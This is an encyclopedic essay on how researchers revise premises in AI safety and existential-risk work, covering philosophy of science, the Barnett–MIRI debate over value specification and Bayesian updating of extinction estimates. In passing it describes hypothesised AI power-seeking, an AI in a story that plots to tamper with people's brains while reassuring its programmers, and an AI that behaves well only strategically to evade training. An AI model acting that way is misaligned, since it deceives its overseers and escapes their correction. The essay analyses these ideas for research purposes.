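# Revising foundational assumptions in AI safety and other existential-risk research

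## What foundational assumptions are and what it means to revise one

A foundational assumption, or premise, of a research field is a claim that much of the field's work relies on, so that the work would have to change if the claim were false. Nineteenth-century astronomers took Newton's law of gravity for granted when they calculated the orbits of the planets. Many AI safety researchers have assumed that human values are hard to put into a machine. Researchers can't test all their premises all the time, because they would have little time for other work. But premises do sometimes turn out to be false, and then it matters a good deal how soon the people who rely on them change course. People disagree about whether researchers who study AI and other threats to human survival are slow to do so, and the question applies to those who dismiss the threats as much as to those who fear them.

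In most fields, a false premise eventually leads to a visible failure, such as a collapsed bridge or a failed drug trial, and people revise what they believed. Human extinction would leave nobody to do that. Humanity's survival so far also doesn't settle much about how large the risk is. Suppose pessimists put the yearly chance of extinction at 1 in 100 and optimists at 1 in 1,000. The pessimists would then expect humanity to survive ten years with a probability of about 90%, and the optimists about 99%, so ten years of survival barely favour the optimists. In *Existential Risk, Creativity & Well-Adapted Science*, Currie describes the typical existential risk as more or less unprecedented, large in scale, complex and improbable. People who study such risks have to rely unusually heavily on premises and indirect evidence.

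Someone who wrongly dismisses an existential danger may have no chance to correct the mistake, while someone who wrongly affirms one can waste money and talent. Cremer and Kemp (2021) warn in *Democratising Risk* of a worse outcome, that people could use the assumptions behind existential-risk research to justify dangerous measures in the name of preventing catastrophe.

### The fields and their premises

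Existential-risk research studies the possible causes, ethical implications and prevention of events that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. It took shape in the early 2000s, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom tried to define existential risk formally. The field is small and largely funded by philanthropy. Its researchers work mostly in nonprofits and university centres, such as the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. Cremer and Kemp count $196 million in grants that one funder, Open Philanthropy, had given for work on potential risks from AI by December 2021, though not all of those risks are existential.

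AI safety overlaps with this field and has outgrown it. Its central problem is alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. AI companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind now employ many of the people who work on it, alongside nonprofits such as Redwood Research and some government agencies. Five premises have organised a great deal of their work:

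- Human values are hard to specify.
- Capable systems will seek power.
- Progress will come in a sudden jump.
- There is only one chance to get alignment right.
- Present systems are poor evidence about much stronger ones.

People who doubt the danger have premises of their own, of which two come up often:

- Language models, the text-trained systems behind today's chatbots, will soon stop improving.
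- Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could match people across most intellectual work, is too speculative to plan around.

The premise about values seemed natural when the leading systems learned by trial and error in simulated worlds. *No, alignment isn't solved*, a 2026 news article in Transformer, reports that prominent researchers were still debating in 2019 whether anyone could get an AI to understand human values. There is now disagreement about exactly what the premise claimed.

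The case for expecting AI systems to seek power is that money, computing power and continued existence help with almost any goal, so a system could pursue power without wanting it for its own sake. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, present this as one of two influential arguments for catastrophic risk and stress that it holds only under certain assumptions. One doubt is about how far a system would go to gain power. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne observe that states also seek power, but that this doesn't lead them to obliterate every competitor.

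Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote the best-known statement of the premise that there is only a single chance. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), he contrasts the "first critical try" at aligning a dangerous system with ordinary science, which usually allows unlimited retries. He also holds that training a system in safe situations will not prepare it for dangerous ones, a strong form of the premise about present systems.

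These claims depend on one another. According to Adamczewski's *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019), Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) used the sudden jump to explain both how a single AI system could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else and why people could not solve alignment by trial and error. The book's argument therefore depends on the jump and loses both of these steps without it.

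AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) objects that AGI starts out as speculation and then "becomes the given assumption" on which people base policy. Sceptical arguments rest on premises too, and *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) examines these arguments philosophically. The claim that language models will soon stop improving is easier to test than most of the others because it includes a rough date and could be proved wrong within a few years.

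### Why a failed prediction settles so little

Two puzzles from astronomy show how hard it can be to tell what a failed prediction means. By the 1840s Uranus, then the most distant known planet, had strayed from the path astronomers had calculated from Newton's theory. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier each proposed that an eighth planet was pulling it off course, and calculated that planet's position. In September 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune 52 arcminutes (just under a degree) from the predicted position.

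Mercury's orbit also didn't match Newton's theory. The point of the orbit nearest the Sun moves forward faster than the theory predicts, by about 41 arcseconds a century (less than an eightieth of a degree) on Simon Newcomb's 1898 figures. Le Verrier tried the same solution and proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, close to the Sun. Astronomers searched for it for half a century without success. In 1915 Einstein replaced Newton's account of gravity with general relativity, which predicted an excess of about 43 arcseconds, within Newcomb's margin of error, without an extra planet.

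The philosopher Karl Popper held that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it. No number of observations can prove a universal law, but one genuine exception refutes it. A theory therefore earns credit by surviving tests of its risky predictions, and for a test to be a real one, "criteria of refutation have to be laid down beforehand". Popper liked to cite the discovery of Neptune as a test that Newton's theory passed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* also relates a reply from Imre Lakatos, his colleague at the London School of Economics. Lakatos argued that if the Berlin observers had found nothing, astronomers would have blamed the atmosphere, or a belt of asteroids hiding the planet, and kept Newton's theory. The case of Mercury supports his argument, since astronomers did keep Newton's theory when they failed to find Vulcan.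 Popper himself allowed that one conflicting observation is never enough in practice to refute a theory, but he condemned ad hoc changes whose only purpose is to avoid refutation.

The French physicist Pierre Duhem had already explained the logical trouble. Let T stand for Newton's laws of motion and gravity, and O for the position where a planet ought to appear. T alone does not yield O. Astronomers also need a bundle of auxiliary assumptions, A: the mass of the Sun, the number of planets, the absence of other forces. The argument then runs:

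If T and A, then O.
Not O.
Therefore, not both T and A.

It follows only that something in the collection is false. As Duhem put it, the experiment "does not designate which one should be changed". The Uranus and Mercury anomalies looked much alike before they were explained, but the fault lay in A for Uranus, because the list of planets was incomplete, and in T for Mercury.

In 1951 the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended the point from physics to all knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, he held that a person can keep any belief, whatever happens, by changing enough others. Gillies (1995), in *The Duhem Thesis and the Quine Thesis*, separates the two claims, which philosophers often combine as the Duhem-Quine thesis, and considers Duhem's slightly too strong even for physics. Some premises are easier to refute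 than others. Kepler's law that planets move in ellipses, for example, can fail quite directly if enough observed positions lie off the ellipse.

Duhem left the choice of what to drop to the scientist's "good sense". But Gillies recounts that in a wartime booklet of 1915, Duhem violently rejected Einstein's relativity as a product of the German mind, so good sense evidently does not protect against prejudice.

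The same structure appears in arguments about AI. The claim that capable systems will seek power implies nothing about a particular chatbot unless we also assume that the chatbot is capable enough and has the right kind of goals. If it does not seek power, a believer can reply, perhaps correctly, that it is still too weak. Likewise, if a new model does well on a hard exam, a sceptic who expects language models to stall can reply, perhaps also correctly, that the exam measured memory.

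The historian of science Thomas Kuhn thought that scientists mostly do not try to refute their basic theories, and that science benefits from this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, he held that a mature science works within a paradigm, a shared set of theories, methods and model solutions that researchers use to solve puzzles. They ignore anomalies or explain them away where they can, as astronomers did with Mercury's orbit. The field enters a crisis only when troublesome anomalies pile up and researchers lose confidence in the paradigm. The crisis may end in a revolution and a new paradigm. Kuhn denied that any rule determines how much a given anomaly should count.

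AI safety may not have a paradigm in this sense. It seems closer to Kuhn's description of immature sciences, in which schools argue over fundamentals. Cremer and Kemp write of an "original paradigm" in existential-risk research, but much of what they include in it is moral, such as the view that people today have an overwhelming duty to secure an enormously valuable future. A failed prediction can refute the factual claims that people attach to this view, but not the view itself.

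Lakatos wanted a standard that would permit what the astronomers did without permitting everything. He judged whole research programmes, which are series of theories that share a hard core of central claims. A protective belt of auxiliary assumptions surrounds the core. When a prediction fails, researchers alter the belt and leave the core alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), a programme is progressive if each altered version makes predictions that neither its predecessor nor its rivals make, and some of these come true. It is degenerating if the altered versions predict nothing new, or if all their new predictions turn out false.

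By this test, the two extra planets were equally respectable proposals when Le Verrier made them, because each was a bold guess about something nobody had identified. Astronomers found Neptune but not Vulcan, and Le Verrier kept adjusting Vulcan's orbit to fit amateurs' reports and predicting passages across the Sun that never took place. Even so, Lakatos thought astronomers were right to keep Newton's theory until Einstein offered a better one.

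A revised premise in AI safety can be judged by whether it still rules out any possible result. "Power-seeking will appear only in stronger systems" is a prediction if its author says how strong, but otherwise it only postpones the test. The forecast that progress will end with the next model does the same if the forecaster repeats it after every model. This standard is hard to apply because Lakatos set no deadline for giving up on a degenerating research programme and allowed that one can recover, so a researcher who stays with one may be stubborn or just early. Nobody can wait for the final prediction of a theory about extinction either, so any fair test has to use smaller predictions that can be checked sooner.

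### Keep, repair, replace or give up

Someone whose premise has met contrary evidence can keep it and treat the evidence as an unsolved puzzle or as irrelevant. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, told Transformer that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because present models are not really superhuman, which is a reason to keep the premise that such models are poor evidence about stronger ones. But people do not hold or drop these premises as a set, and Leike also argues that developers can improve their safeguards step by step as models improve, which goes against the premise that there is only one chance.

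Repairing a premise means keeping it by changing an auxiliary assumption, as astronomers kept Newton's theory of gravity by positing an eighth planet. Language models learn from vast amounts of human text, and some researchers conclude that they already understand human values fairly well. A defender of the old premise can answer that the difficulty lies in making a system act on those values. Whether that answer repairs the premise or restates its original meaning depends on what people wrote before the evidence came in.

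A third course is to replace the argument and keep the conclusion. Adamczewski describes how Paul Christiano and Katja Grace, two researchers on AI risk, dropped the assumption of a sudden jump but went on to argue that misaligned AI could take control of the future from humans even if progress is gradual. Others moved to dangers unrelated to alignment. Outsiders tend to find this suspicious, sometimes rightly, because people who keep a conclusion after every argument for it has failed probably never held it because of those arguments. But the move can be sound. Astronomers still use Newton's equations for most planetary work, though they now consider them a close approximation to Einstein's where gravity is weak, rather than exactly true. The new argument should be able to persuade someone who had never heard the old one. Confidence in the conclusion should also fall when an argument for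 it fails, unless the replacement is strong enough to make up for the loss.

The last possibility is to give the premise up. The researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso has given up the premise that people get only one chance at alignment, which Yudkowsky still holds. Garriga-Alonso writes that alignment is much easier than expected because people can fail at it many times and learn from their mistakes. Other revisions are changes of degree between these two positions. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming that alignment research makes no further progress. This is a large revision, but the publication Transformer compares the remaining risk with that of nuclear war, climate change and engineered pandemics combined.

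### People who change their minds and fields that change their members

Garriga-Alonso also quit his job in AI safety because he saw no point in doing more speculative alignment work. His case shows why a change in one person's belief differs from a change in a field. If ten researchers all put the risk at 40%, and five of them lower it to 10% and leave for other work, a survey of those who remain will still show 40%, although half of the original group changed their minds. Support for a premise can also fall without anyone changing their mind. If ten researchers all accept the premise and thirty newcomers arrive who never did, support drops from 100% to 25%.

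Real shifts probably have both evidential and sociological causes. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum notes that longtermists, people who give great weight to the far future, used to concentrate on preventing extinction and now seem to worry more often about other outcomes, such as extreme concentrations of power. The writer suggests some reasons based on evidence, such as alignment looking more promising than it did, and some sociological ones, but is unsure how much to conclude. Counting how many people hold each view at two dates cannot separate these causes. Separating them requires asking the same people the same question twice, including those who have left the field.

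## Stating the assumption precisely enough to test

Asking the same people the same question twice is only useful if the question contains one definite claim, and premises seldom come in that form. People state them in talks and parables, others paraphrase them for years, and by the time contrary evidence turns up the critics and the defenders may be arguing about different claims. A critic can avoid much of the confusion by working in this order:

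1. Find text that the premise's holders wrote before the evidence arrived, and note the date.
2. Split it into claims that could be true or false independently of one another.
3. Mark which conclusion each claim carries, and whether the conclusion would collapse or merely weaken without it.
4. Show the wording to the holders and revise it until they accept it.
5. Only then ask how the evidence bears on each claim.

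The evidence comes last because knowing the result affects how people word the claim. Critics are tempted to choose a wording the evidence refutes, and defenders one it doesn't contradict. Both sides seem to have done this in a long dispute over what MIRI used to believe about human values.

### Three claims about human values

The language model GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, usually did what its users meant and gave reasonable answers to moral questions. Some people remembered MIRI predicting that an AI would hardly be able to understand human values, so they concluded that MIRI had been wrong for years. MIRI's defenders answered that its writers had never predicted this and had always said the hard part was making an AI care about them.

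The AI researcher Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, thought that both sides had skipped something. He addressed three people at MIRI: Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger. His argument depends on keeping three claims apart:

- Understanding: a very capable AI will know what people value.
- Specification: people can obtain an explicit function, or a judge, that rates outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would.
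- Motivation: an AI will act on those values and not on something else.

Barnett agrees that MIRI always expected a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, to understand human values. He argues that MIRI used to consider specification hard as well as motivation, and that GPT-4 is evidence that specification is easier than MIRI thought. He distinguishes specification from understanding by whether people can access the values. An AI that understands human values perfectly might lie about them or stay silent, whereas someone who has a specification can look up the value of any outcome, and could in principle attach the specification to a machine that seeks the highest-scoring outcome. He doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares whether an outcome is good, but he thinks it comes close to providing a specification, because a user can describe an outcome, ask whether it is good, and get an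 answer about as reliable as an average person's.

### What MIRI had written

The oldest of Barnett's texts, *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), is Yudkowsky's parable about a wish-granting device and someone whose mother is inside a burning building. The person wishes for her to be further from the centre of the building, and the device throws her out of it. The wish left out her life, her health and a great deal else. Yudkowsky adds that a finite message could describe every judgement a person would make, but that the message would not be small. Barnett infers from this that if the judgements are already in an ordinary brain, a judge as good as an ordinary person ought to be good enough.

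He also cites a 2016 talk in which Yudkowsky asks why anyone should expect alignment to be hard, and answers with a story about programmers who give an AI the wrong objective. In a paper from the same year, Soares wrote that "safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called this "pretty realistic" for a fictional depiction of AI. He then treated choosing an objective and pursuing it as separate parts of the problem, and said that the critical work lay mostly in designing a good process for learning values and in connecting the output of that process to the AI's search for actions.

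MIRI's technical agenda, which Barnett quotes in a footnote, is harder to fit to either side's case. It describes writing out an operator's full intentions in machine-readable form as "implausible if not impossible", even for simple tasks, which supports Barnett. But it then proposes that an AI could learn values from data, much as it can learn to recognise cats, and this is roughly what happened. It also warns that an AI clever enough to work out the intended goals would still need its builders to make it pursue them, which anticipates MIRI's defence.

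### The replies

Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard to get a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He thinks accurate beliefs are straightforward to produce, at least in theory, but preferences are hard to shape. His parable, *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, is part of a longer argument that human wishes are complicated, so what has to go into an AI's preferences is complicated too, and putting it there is harder and more dangerous than putting in a single bit of information. He said better predictions help with this only a little, and compared them to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which would need bearings, though bearings were never the main obstacle. He admitted that MIRI had not expected GPT-4, and so had not worded its explanations to prevent misreadings that GPT-4 would later make natural. In 2024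 he added a note to the parable protesting that people were misrepresenting it and pointing out that the device in the story is not an AI.

Bensinger restored the context of each quotation. In the story from the 2016 talk, programmers build an AI to produce smiles, and it asks them in English whether it may inject people with heroin. They forbid it. Later it plans to tamper with people's brains instead, realises that the programmers would object to this too, and keeps acting in ways that reassure them. An AI that can do all this understands its makers quite well. The sentence from Soares's paper concerns finding the part of an AI's world-model that represents a person's preferences and linking it to the AI's own goals in a way that survives changes to the model. Soares's example is an AI that values diamond and identifies it by its carbon atoms. If the AI moves to a physics of protons, neutrons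 and electrons, it may no longer find any carbon atoms to value.

Bensinger answered that the broom had the wrong goal, not the wrong beliefs. Even for a small task, it is hard to specify a goal that a machine could maximise without serious side effects. For instance, a machine that maximises the probability of a full cauldron always has some reason to pour in more water. He also doubted that a machine judge would be much use, because people could already consult human values by asking a human. A program that dials a random phone number and asks what is good would do the same, and nobody thinks it would solve part of alignment.

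Bensinger conceded more than the others. He and Yudkowsky had not predicted that AI would handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 before it could match humans at general science, and he called this "an update to some of our models of AI". He thought MIRI's term "value specification" had probably been needlessly confusing. MIRI had settled on it in 2014 for the part of alignment that would remain once someone could reliably get an AI to maximise something simple, such as diamond. He also said that one of his early essays, which people often quote in MIRI's defence, made some points that now seemed false or confusingly written.

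Soares replied that giving acceptable answers to everyday moral questions has little to do with getting a powerful AI to pursue good outcomes over a long period. He recalled predicting to people at an AI company, in late 2021 or early 2022, that ethical questions would be no harder for language models than other questions. He expects bad results from any attempt to aim a powerful system at GPT-4's concept of what is moral. He thinks that what people would want from a very strange future depends on how they reflect and resolve their inner conflicts, and that it can't be inferred from the answers they approve of today. His rough guess was that at least 80% of the problem is aiming an AI at any chosen target, and the rest is choosing the target.

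One defender of MIRI's position argued that good motivation is much harder to train into an AI than understanding. An AI with false beliefs will do worse at many tasks, so training tends to correct it, whereas an AI with bad preferences need not be any worse at astronomy or economics. A critic answered that developers choose what training rewards and can penalise bad conduct as directly as they penalise mistakes. The defender replied that an AI with some unrelated goal might behave well because it has worked out that good behaviour serves that goal, so training would have nothing to penalise. GPT-4's skill as a judge doesn't show which of them is right.

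Barnett complained that all three of his critics had answered a claim he had explicitly disowned, that AI would fail to understand human values. His answer to the telephone example was better than they allowed. Developers train AI systems with a reward model, which scores the system's behaviour, and he thought a good specification of values was basically what they needed to build one. A program can also make far more judgements than any person on the phone.

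### Who was right about what

The positions are closer than the tone of the exchange suggests:

| Claim | What depends on it | MIRI's writers | Barnett |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Little, since an AI could understand values and ignore them | Always expected it from a superintelligence, but not so much of it so early | Agrees that they expected it |
| Specification | Whether developers have a usable target | A smaller part of the problem, which GPT-4 does not solve | MIRI once thought it hard, and GPT-4 comes close |
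| Motivation | Most of the case for expecting disaster | The main difficulty, and unsolved | Unsolved, with little evidence on how hard it is |

MIRI did not predict that a superintelligence would fail to understand people. Soares wrote in the abstract of his value-learning paper that a machine able to understand its designers' intentions "would not necessarily act as intended", and Barnett never disputed the point.

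MIRI's writers thought motivation was hard, but they also treated the content of an AI's goals as an open problem in its own right. Yudkowsky listed the complexity of value among his reasons for expecting alignment to be difficult, and Bensinger describes specification, in MIRI's sense, as "a smallish but nontrivial part of the problem".

A later reviewer of Barnett's post went further and described the change as one that "we", the wider community, had all made. The reviewer wrote that people in 2007 thought it impossible to safely extract even approximate human values into a convenient format, and that by 2023 they had learned that a properly trained language model could do it. This is some support for Barnett, from someone who seems to identify with the older view. But the reviewer was looking back over many years and didn't specify which people had held that view.

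The texts don't make clear how good a specification had to be. An undemanding reading is that it had to rate plain descriptions of outcomes about as well as an average person does. A more demanding reading is that it had to keep picking out good outcomes even when a far more capable system was searching for whatever scored highest. The parable about wishes fits the undemanding reading fairly well. The story about smiles fits the demanding one, because the goal works until the AI becomes clever enough to find bad ways of meeting it. A MIRI reference page from about 2017, probably by Yudkowsky, also fits the demanding reading better, since the function it describes has to yield "our true intended notion of value V in all its glory".

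Barnett objects that Yudkowsky has never required perfection. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says he would settle for an AI that reliably doesn't kill everyone. This doesn't fully resolve the difficulty, because a modest aim may still need a very good specification. For example, a bridge only has to stay up, but the engineer needs accurate figures to make sure it does under a heavy load.

Barnett makes the stronger case that MIRI saw specification as a hard problem of its own, but his critics argue more convincingly that GPT-4 doesn't provide what MIRI meant by it. Even if Barnett is right about the meaning, that only weakens MIRI's conclusion. One commenter noted that Yudkowsky's list in *AGI Ruin* has 43 entries, and estimated that an easier specification problem would remove part of one.

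Two statements would have separated the readings before anyone argued about evidence:

- Nobody will have a program that rates plain descriptions of outcomes about as well as an average person until AI matches human scientists.
- No such program will keep giving good ratings when a much more capable system searches for outcomes that it rates highly.

GPT-4 is strong evidence against the statement about timing but has little bearing on the one about search. Bensinger's concession suggests that he and Yudkowsky would have accepted something like the statement about timing, though not that their case for danger depended on it. In 2010 Yudkowsky replied "Well said" to a comment that controlling the Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English, which suggests he expected language to come late but doesn't show that he thought language was what made alignment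 hard.

Barnett did ask Soares for a statement of this kind, namely a moral task that people could do but language models would still be unable to do by, say, 2028. Soares doubted that the request addressed their disagreement, but he offered a prediction. He didn't expect the next generation of models, if trained only on text from before 1991, to invent proposals like Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" when asked what superintelligent machines should do. Under that proposal, an AI should pursue what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer. Soares called his prediction only a tangential test of the relevant ability. Few ordinary people would pass it either, so it is unclear what a model's failure would show about the standard Barnett had in mind.

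### Memory, caricature and replaced arguments

People who rely on memory instead of the dated text can seriously misstate what was claimed. One critic of MIRI's older ideas recalled an exchange from around 2017 in which Yudkowsky had said that deep learning, the neural-network method behind today's systems, would not lead to AGI. That would have meant he later reversed himself on a large question without explaining why. In January 2026 the critic found the old Facebook comments, saw that the recollection had important details wrong, and struck it out. Defenders depend on memory too. Soares's account of his prediction about ethical questions comes from his own memory, and Yudkowsky said he wished someone had archived the old conversations so that he could search them for proof. The reviewer who wrote of a general update suspected that people in middle age become worse at noticing that they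 have changed their minds, and did not claim to be an exception.

A disclaimer may not be enough to correct a caricature. Barnett wrote more than once that he was not accusing MIRI of thinking AI would lack an understanding of human values, but his critics still thought he was. He had made the misreading easier by opening with what he called a very rough caricature of both sides, in which MIRI considers aiming the AI to be 99% of the problem, and by adding one of his clarifying paragraphs only after they had replied. Seth Herd, who reviewed the post later, thought it extremely important but badly executed, and suspected that its confrontational tone had prevented progress.

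A year after publishing, Barnett agreed that he had been careless with his language and restated his main point. He wrote that people who theorised about AI safety around 2015 commonly expected an AI to pursue a slightly flawed goal rigidly and to its extreme, whereas language models usually act on what the user intended. This version is plainer and easier to test, but it is a different claim about a much larger group of people. Showing that it is true would not show that MIRI's three writers were wrong about specification.

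Showing the three claims to MIRI before publication might have prevented much of this misunderstanding. Bensinger understood what Barnett meant by specification only after a further exchange in the comments. He then said that MIRI had never considered such a tool an important part of the alignment problem. They still disagreed, but now about how important a claim had been, and people can at least look for evidence of that in the old texts.

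People can also keep a conclusion after dropping the argument that first supported it, and a critic may then refute a premise that nobody uses any more. Adamczewski found three features in Bostrom's original case: alignment as the source of the danger, a sudden jump in capability, and a likely catastrophe as the result. Later arguments dropped one or more of these, so Adamczewski wanted people who gave priority to AI to say which argument actually persuaded them. In 2020 Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, criticised the classic arguments along similar lines. He thought that they relied heavily on a sudden jump, and that they treated an AI's abilities and goals as separate when developers in practice shape the two together. He still wanted more people to work on the risk. These criticisms remain useful as history and as a check on the original case,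 but disproving the sudden jump does not answer Christiano's gradual version.

A similar dispute concerns the book that Yudkowsky and Soares published in 2025. One critic complained that the technology had changed completely since 2008 while the core of MIRI's story had not, although its research programme has. In 2006 Yudkowsky feared that the values of a hand-built AI would change drastically as it improved itself. The book puts more weight on the fact that developers now grow AI systems through training and cannot put values in by hand. A defender replied that the old layer of the argument still holds, and that deep learning made Yudkowsky more pessimistic by adding a new one. Both accounts are plausible. A dated list of claims, with the conclusion each one supported at the time, would show whether Yudkowsky added the new layer before or after the old one ran into problems. Without one,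 people start to suspect that nothing could falsify the theory.

### Extracting premises with language models

Splitting texts into claims by hand is slow. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to do it for 493 long interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, released between April 2018 and March 2026. The models summarised what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI. DeepSeek and Claude independently broke each summary into conclusions and premises, and GPT-4.1 compared their work with the source and produced a final version. The method sorts premises into facts, forecasts, causal beliefs, definitions and evaluations. It produced 1,943 conclusions, most with four to seven premises.

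The models then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments and looked for contradictory premises. They separated root disagreements from derivative ones, which would disappear if the root were resolved. This is close to asking which premises a dispute depends on. One comparison was between the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who considers the catastrophic risks overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks that nobody can keep a superintelligence under control permanently. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace and whether people could recover from a failure. From ordinary talk, the models had identified two premises that have organised work on AI safety, namely that AI will advance in a sudden jump and that people will have only one chance to make it safe.

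Across the whole debate on existential risk, Koçak and colleagues found that 40% of root disagreements were about causal beliefs and 26% were about forecasts. Only 19% were about facts, although facts accounted for 39% of the premises in the arguments. People who want to test a premise in this debate should therefore expect to work mostly on specifying forecasts and causal claims. That is mildly encouraging, because they can put a date on a forecast and state the conditions under which a causal claim should hold.

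The method is weakest at recovering what speakers leave unstated, which was also the hardest part of the Barnett dispute. For 76% of the conclusions, the models had to supply at least one premise that the speaker never stated, assuming that the speaker's reasoning was coherent. Speakers also left about 40% of definitions unstated. One example of such a definition is whether "specifying" human values includes making the result withstand a powerful optimiser. A model would have to pick one reading, and somebody would call it a caricature. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments, found nothing invented, and had no reservations about 196 of them. This is good evidence that the models don't make things up, but only the speakers could confirm what they had left unsaid, and nobody asked them. The sample is also narrow, because the speakers were all guests on a single podcast,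 and Koçak and colleagues don't judge whether the premises are true.

The comparisons also make changes of mind hard to track because they pair arguments from any two episodes, regardless of date. An argument from Sam Altman in episode 367, for example, is compared with one from the investor Ray Dalio in episode 54. Guests who spoke years apart may contradict each other only because the evidence changed in between. Koçak and colleagues also excluded every pair in which both arguments came from the same person, since they were studying disagreement between people. There were 40 such pairs on existential risk, each with an optimistic and a pessimistic conclusion from one speaker, and a study of revision could begin with those.

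## Working out how far new evidence should move a belief

People who agree on what a premise claims can still disagree about how far an observation should move them. There is a rule of probability for this, which goes back to the eighteenth-century minister Thomas Bayes. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 50% makes odds of 1, and a probability of 20% makes odds of 0.25, or one to four. Bayes' rule is then:

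new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how probable the observation was if the claim is true, divided by how probable it was if the claim is false. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 20% chance of having an infection, and orders a test that comes out positive for 90% of infected people and 10% of healthy ones. A positive result has a ratio of 9, which multiplies the odds from 0.25 to 2.25 and raises the probability from 20% to 69%. An observation with a ratio of 1 should not change the belief, however striking it is. Ten years of human survival, which pessimists and optimists would both have expected, has a ratio of only about 1.1 in the optimists' favour.

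### Two changes of mind

The rule also works backwards. If only the evidence changed someone's odds, dividing their new odds by their old odds shows how strong the evidence must have been.

For example, Dalrymple cut his estimate of the probability of extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%. The smallest drop within those ranges, from 40% to 8%, requires evidence that is about 8 times as likely if AI will not cause extinction as if it will. The largest, from 50% to 5%, requires a ratio of 19, and the drop between the midpoints requires about 12.

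Liam Robins, a writer in Washington, moved the other way. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (2026), he reports that his probability of an AI catastrophe rose from 3.38% to 17.42% in about a year, which implies a ratio of 6 towards danger. His published working shows that most of the rise didn't come from evidence. He starts from 11 claims, any of which would be a reason not to expect catastrophe, and combines his probabilities for them into what he calls his inside view. That probability rose only from 37.5% to 42.22%, a ratio of about 1.2.

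The rest came from changing the model. A year earlier, Robins had cut his inside-view estimate more than tenfold for three reasons: past prophecies of doom had failed, AI developers and officials seemed unworried, and superforecasters (people with a strong measured record in forecasting tournaments) thought the risk was low. He now considers the first two reasons mistaken. He still accounts for the third by giving 60% of the weight to the superforecasters' estimate of a 0.88% chance of catastrophe by 2050 and 40% to his own, which yields 17.42%. With the old discount, the year's evidence would have raised his estimate from 3.38% to only about 4%.

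It is fine to correct a bad model, but the size of the correction doesn't measure what happened in the world that year. The same may be true of Dalrymple. Transformer gives two reasons for his optimism. He found current models more aligned than he had anticipated, and he is hopeful about methods in which weaker, trusted AI systems help people watch stronger ones. Neither reason comes with a number, so although his evidence would need a ratio of 12, we can't tell whether it was that strong.

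### What could carry a ratio of twelve

An observation has a likelihood ratio of 12 if, for example, it had a 96% chance of occurring in a safe world and an 8% chance in a dangerous one. Few observations about AI are such strong evidence, but several weaker ones can be as strong together. The ratios of independent observations multiply, so three with a ratio of 2.3 each have a combined ratio of about 12.

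Likelihood ratios can be multiplied together like this only if the pieces of evidence are independent. If each friendly conversation with a chatbot favoured safety by just 1%, and the conversations were independent, 250 of them would give a combined ratio of 12, and anyone could gather that much evidence in a week. But the conversations all come from the same training, so after the first few, both sides would predict the rest. Results from different companies are a little more independent, although the companies use similar methods.

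The optimists have several observations that are at least partly independent. Models learned a good understanding of human values from human text. Progress came in small steps. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, told Transformer that basic methods for overseeing systems smarter than people had worked better than he expected. Each observation could plausibly justify a likelihood ratio of 1.5 or 2 in favor of optimism about AI roughly like today's. But Greenblatt expects a lot to start breaking down once models are far beyond human ability, and much of the disagreement is about whether the same ratios would apply to those models.

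### Whether today's models are evidence about stronger ones

Good behaviour from current models is strong evidence of safety only if it would be unlikely if AI were going to turn out dangerous. Suppose the chance of seeing models behave as well as they do is 95% if AI will turn out safe. The table starts from a 45% estimate of danger, the middle of Dalrymple's old range, and varies the chance of seeing the same behaviour if AI will turn out dangerous.

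| Chance of good behaviour now, if AI will prove dangerous | Likelihood ratio in favour of safety | New estimate of danger |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 12 | 6% |
| 50% | 1.9 | 30% |
| 90% | 1.06 | 44% |
| 95% | 1 | 45% |

Anyone who reaches Dalrymple's new estimate from good behaviour alone has to believe something like the first row, where dangerous AI would almost certainly have visibly misbehaved by now. For someone who believes the last row, even years of good behaviour would not be evidence about whether AI is dangerous.

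Garriga-Alonso and Leike's case for iteration also supports learning from today's models. Garriga-Alonso thinks that no new model will suddenly be able to overpower everyone else, because a new model takes so much capital, models improve rather slowly during training, and progress has been extremely smooth. If so, each generation of models is evidence about the next. That evidence is still weaker for more distant generations. If each generation has a 90% chance of resembling the one before it in the ways that matter, the chance that the resemblance holds for ten generations is about 35%. But iterating lets developers check again at each generation.

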